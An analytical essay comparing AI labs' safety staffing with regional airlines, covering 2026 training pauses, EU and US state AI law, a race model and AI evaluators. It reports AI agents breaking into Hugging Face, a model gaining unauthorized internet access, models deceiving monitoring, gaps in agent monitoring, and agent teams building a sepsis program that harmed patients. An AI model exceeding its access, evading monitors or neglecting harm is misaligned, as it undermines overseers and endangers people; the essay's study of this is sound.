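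Events later in the year were more encouraging than these revisions. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest flagship model, after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's evaluators, or the executives who listen to them, could still stop a release after the summer's reorganization. In practice, the delay lasted about six weeks. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. We would expect a short delay if OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but also if it was eager to launch.

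### Pauses and delays

OpenAI also interrupted training twice. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause and more security controls (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, the company also requires a review at which someone can block it.

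Anthropic went further in one respect, because it acted without an incident prompting it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the company has stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI.

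The six-week delay probably costs Anthropic far more than its evaluators' salaries, so a company trying to save money on safety would be unlikely to choose it. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic will make no sacrifice for safety unless its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) had taken that view a month earlier in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's filing for its share sale. He concluded that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic had understated in the filing how much it would pay for safety.

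The delay may not improve safety much, however. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The extra weeks could still be useful, even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time, provided the safety staff use them to improve their checks.

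No regulator is reported to have ordered these pauses, which is evidence against the third premise, that firms restore safety only when forced to. OpenAI's pauses are the weaker evidence because both followed embarrassing failures. They are also more like an airline grounding its fleet after a near miss than one hiring another inspector, since staff may return to the same workload when a pause ends.

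### Do outsiders see more or less?

Outside evaluators are the most likely to provide an independent check. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published in October, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. A company bent on avoiding scrutiny wouldn't have allowed either check, although the dismissal of researchers who had dealt with METR might discourage staff from helping with the next one.

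The Future of Life Institute's surveys give a rough measure of how open AI labs are. The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) found a clear gap in risk assessment and disclosure between the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and other labs, including xAI and Meta. At that time, xAI had answered the institute's questions, and Meta was the only large American lab that hadn't.

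Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relying largely on what the companies had made public. Five companies completed the index's survey, and xAI was among the four that didn't respond. Protection against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) was the weakest category across the industry. The grades are better evidence of companies' policies and disclosure than of whether they have enough evaluators, and a lab with a good team could lose marks for saying little about it.

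A lab can answer a survey with almost no effort or risk, but letting evaluators see unreleased models and internal monitoring is riskier because they may find something that delays a launch. Researchers dismissed by OpenAI urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. Unless the law requires such access, a lab can narrow or withdraw it without cutting staff.

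## What the law requires of AI labs' safety staffing

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or California, and none passed by Congress, sets a minimum number of safety staff for an AI lab. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that calls for qualified evaluators, "adequate staffing" and a risk executive who doesn't also run research. California law protects safety staff who report dangers.

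### "Adequate staffing" in the EU

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act doesn't specify how many people must do this work.

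The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) fills in some of the law's detail. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects labs to test and secure their models. Labs can show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

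Signatory labs commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Under an appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. A PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work can each indicate this.

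The appendix also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a numerical minimum, and it covers time rather than headcount. A lab that tested a new model for only a few days would need a good reason for the shorter period.

Labs must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well. They can skip this if the new model is about as safe as an existing one, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified.

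Under the Code, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks. The monitoring executive must not also run research or products. OpenAI could therefore follow this arrangement without undoing last summer's merger of safety and research, provided that another senior executive did the monitoring. The Code also accepts other ways of meeting the commitment. A chief risk officer is not a fully independent check, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

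A lab that halved its safety team would have to argue that the remaining staff were adequate. It would also have to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing the resources its evaluators had. The Code doesn't require a headcount in that report, but the AI Office should be able to notice a large cut more easily than the public could.

Standards could slip because the Code defines "appropriate" partly by best practice, and best practice as what AI companies themselves accept as working best. If every lab came to regard a smaller team as normal, it would be harder to show that any one of them was understaffed.

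The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls, access to models and requests for information among the Commission's powers. The act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Enforcement depends on the regulator's own staffing. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its staff but said they were too few and constantly working to urgent deadlines. The FAA had a similar shortage of inspectors after deregulation.

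### Could a California lab halve its safety team?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose one of these companies cuts its safety team from 200 people to 100. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), shows what would follow under each main clause.

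SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including outside assessment and internal governance, but staffing isn't one of them. The cut is therefore lawful as long as 100 people can do everything the company promises in the framework.

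A company that can't keep the promises in its safety framework can promise less, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Having to explain the change in public may discourage some companies, but nobody has to approve it. If the framework never mentioned team size or testing time, the company doesn't have to announce cuts to either. Airlines have similar freedom under the rules on safety management systems.

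When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A smaller team could run fewer tests and summarize those. The company could also report that no outside evaluators took part, unless its framework had promised otherwise. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

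SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. After the cut, the company couldn't keep telling the public that 200 people were managing that risk, but it could stop giving a number.

The clause on incidents has a more serious weakness because it relies on companies to discover them. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which a company may never discover unless somebody is looking. A company with half the staff might find fewer incidents and so report fewer. The state would then see a better record from a less careful company, as can happen with airlines' incident reports.

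The whistleblower clauses restrict the company's ability to dismiss employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. If a dismissed evaluator shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would be easier to prove if the company had laid off 100 people than if it had dismissed only a few critics.

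SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and safety staff colleagues who have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list omits outside evaluators such as METR, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. If each of the 100 lost employees had cost $555,000 a year, the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, the company would save $55.5 million annually. It would have to pay the maximum penalty for 56 violations a year to cancel out those savings. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion, so a 4% chance of paying it each year would cancel out the savings on average.

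SB 53 does more to expose companies' broken promises than to make them promise enough, so a company could halve its safety team and still comply.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

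A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk. The department will also have broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use that power to ask for more detail about safety teams, but it is unclear whether it could require a minimum size.

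Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent third-party audits. These begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors will check whether labs comply with their own standards. An auditor could catch a lab whose reduced team skipped promised tests, but would have less to object to if the lab had first removed those tests from its standards.

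| Law | What a large lab must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Could the lab halve its safety team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the remaining staff can do the work |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it still follows its framework |
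| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework, report incidents | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, unless new state rules prevent it |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Publish a framework and, from 2028, undergo annual audits | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, if it still follows its framework |

### Federal attempts to override the states

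President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Its aim is a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC argues no president or agency can repeal them, and that the group has contested every federal attempt since the order.

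Congress could override state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and the federal government, so an agency buying AI could in principle weaken the law for one company.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent checks of the largest developers but still override state safeguards.

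House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as still before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

In June, OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then barring the states from regulating the same matters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). This would give labs a single set of rules, but if Congress copied the state laws as they stand, federal law would still set no minimum staffing level, and no state could add one.

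### Proposals for a floor

The simplest staffing rule would require a minimum share of employees to work on safety. At the four labs Olson counted, a 5% minimum would mean about 550 safety staff instead of 373. An inspector could check this from a payroll if everyone agreed on what a safety job was, but the very different counts for OpenAI show that they don't. A lab could meet the minimum by giving existing employees new titles.

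A lab could also hire weak evaluators. Suppose it replaces one evaluator who misses 10 dangers in 100 with two cheaper ones who each miss 40. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 16 in 100, so the check is worse despite the doubled headcount. If both have the same gap in their training, the pair could miss as many as 40. Requiring a qualification would help, but people can meet such a requirement with experience that isn't very relevant, as pilots can under the 1,500-hour rule.

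A spending floor would let labs choose between people, computing power and outside help. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The main objection is again that safety is hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a lab could count a lot of ordinary development as safety spending.

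A minimum testing period would deal more directly with the pressure to release quickly. The EU's 20 business days could become a firm requirement, but a fixed period might needlessly delay minor updates. It would also achieve little if a lab had too few testers to use the time well.

Independent audits have more political support than any of these. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the organizations that verify the work of very large developers. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

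The bill would also have a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for labs' frameworks. This could fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits, since a lab could no longer pass by promising very little. The under secretary might also require each lab to show in its framework that its safety team is large enough for the work.

However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for providing no way for whistleblowers to report violations. An auditor who visits once a year may depend on employees to explain what has changed since the last visit.

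The quality of the audits would also depend on the new regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary's position. That official would have to write the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, decide what an assessment must include, and revoke the licenses of auditors who do poor work. If the office had too few staff to do this, labs could choose lenient auditors without the government noticing.

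## How far the airline record predicts what AI labs will do

The first problem for the fourth premise, that AI labs resemble airlines in the respects that matter, is that their budgets differ. A regional airline spends nearly half its operating budget on labor, so it can hardly save money without affecting the people who check each other's work. An AI lab spends about half its budget on computing, so it has another large expense it could cut.

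Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). That is about 53% of its operating expenses, calculated from the revenue and operating loss in the company's filings (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's audited costs for 2025 were $34 billion (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). About half of that, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). That share is only a rough guide to OpenAI's spending on computing, because the company also buys computing elsewhere and may pay Microsoft for other things.

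Staff are also expensive. OpenAI's stock pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock pay, of $10.9 billion. Stock pay alone therefore made up roughly 11% of its costs.

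But safety staff are a tiny part of the payroll. Even if OpenAI paid each of its roughly 200 safety staff the salary it advertised for its head of preparedness, the total of $111 million a year would be only 0.3% of its 2025 costs. Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on computing it had rented at short notice, enough to pay 200 people that salary for 45 years. A lab that wanted to save money could save far more by cutting other costs.

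A lab could come under similar pressure to cut labor costs if its revenue fell. Regional airlines cut labor costs because they control few of their other costs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If customers left, it could not quickly get out of those contracts, and payroll would be one of the few large costs it could still cut.

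Anthropic is nowhere near that point. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But price competition has begun. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss, and OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively.

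### A safety team without enough computing

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got anything close to that. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more in between.

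One of these people said nobody had defined the promise. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The percentages referred to the computing OpenAI had in 2023, so even a steady 5% a year would have been a shrinking share of the company's total as it grew. If the total had tripled every year, that share would have been about 0.2% by the fourth year. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

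Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to him. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but another said it had been there from the start. So office politics may have mattered as well as scarcity.

About 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI dissolved it, so it would have looked well staffed by headcount. The team did research rather than checking models before release, but evaluators also need computing to run their tests, so a lab could weaken their work in the same way, by limiting their computing, without losing any employees.

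Delays also cost money. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If delaying a new model by a month cost only 5% of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $280 million, or two and a half times the yearly cost of those 200 people. A lab should then be willing to hire more evaluators if that would shorten testing. Unlike an airline saving money on first officers, a lab under time pressure can therefore employ more safety staff while giving each model less scrutiny.

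The pressure may be growing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research. The November amendment adds that Anthropic may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of that research. If models arrive faster, evaluators will have less time for each one.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race could push developers to cut safety even if wages played no part. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

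A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

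s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises it, because cutting corners helps less when ability decides the race.

How much safety a team chooses depends on whether it knows the other teams' capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

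| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the results show that information makes the race more dangerous. AI labs publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are probably closest to the bottom row.

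In the limited liability argument, an airline cuts safety because most of the harm from a crash falls on others. In a race, a team would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone, but it still cuts safety because it would hate to lose. This can happen without financial trouble or expensive staff, so a racing lab's healthy balance sheet offers little reassurance.

Nobody knows μ or e for real labs, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has one race with one winner, while real labs release one AI system after another, share the market and can learn from each other's accidents. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although a more reliable system is often a better product, and it leaves out regulators. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the risk by building trust, merging, or agreeing to hold back together. In the model, Anthropic's six-week training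 delay in November makes sense only if the company was far enough ahead to wait or didn't much mind a rival winning.

### Failures, victims and standards

An airliner crash is impossible to hide, and investigators who don't work for the airline publish the causes. The public learned of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face partly because there was an outside victim. When a model deceives its developer's monitoring, people outside the lab may not notice. A lab could therefore let its safeguards erode further than an airline could before anyone stopped it.

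On the other hand, a lab can run the same dangerous scenario thousands of times and count how often a check fails. Airlines can't do this, and researchers would need decades of flights to detect a small change in accident risk. A lab therefore has much less excuse for not knowing how much its evaluators add to safety.

An AI failure is also more likely to harm people who aren't the company's customers. Almost everyone who died in the Colgan crash was on the aircraft, but an AI system that helps someone build a weapon could mostly hurt people who have never used it. Customers would then have even less reason to punish the lab than passengers have to punish an airline. A regional airline worth $200 million might ignore most of the cost of a $1 billion accident because it couldn't pay it, but Anthropic could pay that amount many times over and so has no reason to ignore it. The limited liability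 argument applies to a lab only for catastrophes that would cost more than the whole lab is worth, which are the ones its most important safety staff are there to prevent.

Aviation also has a settled standard of safe practice, down to the number of pilots and which mechanic may inspect a repair. AI labs mostly write their own standards, and even the EU's voluntary code defines good practice partly by what the labs accept. This weakens the airline comparison in one respect. Airlines let the first officer's role weaken instead of removing it partly because the law required them to keep it. Since no law stops a lab from removing an evaluator, the better reason to expect labs to keep their safety staff is that those staff cost so little.

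Some labs also have unusual owners and boards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and a trust with no financial stake that can elect most of the directors. Such a board could spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

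### Safety staff who can leave

A regional pilot who changes airlines loses seniority and the pay that comes with it, but AI safety researchers are in demand at rival labs. OpenAI, for example, hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic. In 2024 Fortune named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman, in addition to the two leaders of the Superalignment team. The threat of leaving gives safety staff some influence, and a public resignation can warn outsiders, but each departure leaves one fewer person inside to object.

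Speaking out has been harder than leaving. Under OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company, and would lose them if they refused to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Some of Kahn's sources still wouldn't give their names because they feared losing their shares.

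Owning company stock can compromise a safety evaluator's judgment even if nobody threatens to take the stock away. An evaluator with most of their savings in it gains from a successful launch and loses from a delay. Colgan's first officer would have had to pay for a hotel room if she had called in sick, but an evaluator who holds back a flagship model could lose far more on paper. However, a disaster would also ruin the stock's value, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful.

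### When AI systems do the checking

AI evaluators can ease a shortage of time because they can read thousands of transcripts overnight. Airlines made a similar change when they replaced flight engineers, largely with automation and without clear harm. But cockpit automation doesn't share the pilots' misconceptions, whereas an AI evaluator may have learned from much the same data as the model it is checking, or may even be a copy of it. One gap in training can then cause both the error and the failure to notice it.

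Suppose a human evaluator misses 20 of every 100 dangerous behaviors in a new model, while an AI evaluator misses only 10 in 100 in trials where people plant problems for it to find. But suppose also that 30 of every 100 dangerous behaviors in the new model come from a misconception that the model and the AI evaluator share, and the AI evaluator misses all of those. It then misses 37 in total (those 30 plus a tenth of the other 70), nearly twice as many as the person. The trials wouldn't reveal this, because people can only plant problems they have thought of.

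A second copy of the same evaluator would still miss at least 30. A person checking alongside the first evaluator would reduce that to about 7, if their misses were unrelated. Human evaluators may therefore be most useful to a lab that already uses AI to check its models, even if they catch less on their own than the AI does. An evaluator built by another company might also help, though evaluators trained on similar data could share some gaps.

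### Teams of agents that leave safety to each other

A lab could also hand evaluation to a team of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave safely as single agents still do so in a team. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

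No agent could meet both the cost and safety targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues had either a single agent build the whole program or a manager agent divide the work among eight coders running on the same model. They ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

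In another task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A lab therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different job.

Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to notice that it was harming patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. They tended to stay within their own part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the recommender task, these behaviors consistently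 explained part of the gap for only one model.

Most remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, though the results were uneven for two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised the score by 32 points and worked most consistently.

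Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. On the one model they report in detail, teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored better on ethics than a single agent.

This is the shirking that Sagan worried about, though these systems have no salary and never get tired. It also resembles the situation at Continental Express in Houston, which had neither the lead mechanic nor the lead inspector that its manual called for. If people behave similarly, whether one person has authority over all of a model's risks matters more than whether OpenAI still calls its Preparedness staff a team.

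The experiment used only Claude models, and it forced a conflict between safety and cost that may be sharper than most real ones. The evaluator that read the transcripts and graded the consulting proposals was also a Claude model. The experiment is better evidence about teams of agents than about human staff, but it shows that a check can weaken when an organization adds workers, even if nobody is trying to save money.

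### Predictions that could prove false

If AI labs follow the regional airlines, several things should happen by the end of 2028.

Labs will make their safety staff less independent before they cut the number of staff. Air Midwest's contractor had an inspector on duty at Huntington, but he had just trained the mechanic whose work he approved. OpenAI's merger of safety and research last summer fits this pattern, but it has already happened, so a fair test of the prediction needs another lab or OpenAI's next change. The prediction would be wrong if a lab dismissed a quarter of its evaluators but left the rest with the same reporting line and the same power to stop a release.

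Labs will also cut testing time before they cut safety staff. At Huntington, the mechanic and inspector skipped nine steps of a procedure shortly after the contractor had increased its maintenance staff by 20%, and regional airlines' contracts reward punctuality. The prediction is wrong if labs spend as long as before on testing each new flagship model while their safety teams shrink. Counting calendar days could mislead, because AI evaluators get more done in a day. The number of planned tests a lab skipped or finished only after release would be a better measure, but labs would have to disclose it.

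Labs that have fallen behind will cut safety work more than the leaders do. Rose found the link between poor profits and accidents mainly at smaller carriers, and in the race model a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. This is the least certain of the predictions, because Rose's data end in 1986 and, in the same model, a leader takes large risks when everyone can see that its lead is small. Headcount alone can't test the prediction, since xAI has only two or three safety staff and little room to cut further. The prediction fails if labs with weaker models test them for as long as the leaders do and publish equally thorough risk assessments.

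A lab whose revenue falls for two quarters in a row will cut its safety staff by at least as large a share as the rest of its workforce. Regional airlines cut labor costs because they control few other costs, and when an auditor asked for more inspectors at Huntington, the contractor hired mechanics instead. The prediction would be wrong if such a lab resold computing capacity or laid off salespeople but kept its evaluators. Anthropic's revenue is still growing quickly, so the prediction may never be tested there.

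Labs will replace human evaluators with AI systems before they publish a comparison of what each misses. Airlines could drop the flight engineer only on aircraft that the FAA had assessed for a crew of two, but labs don't need a regulator's approval to replace evaluators. The prediction is wrong if a lab gives people and AI systems the same set of dangerous behaviors to find and publishes both error rates before cutting the number of human evaluators.

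No government will impose a binding staffing floor or minimum testing period on AI labs until an official inquiry blames an AI model for deaths or for at least $1 billion in damage. The FAA withdrew its 1995 proposal on pilots' rest when the industry objected, and Congress ordered new rest rules and the 1,500-hour rule only after the Colgan crash. The EU is the most likely to prove this prediction wrong, because it could make the 20 business days in its voluntary code a legal requirement. The labs' voluntary pauses in 2026 don't count against the prediction, because they set no binding minimum.
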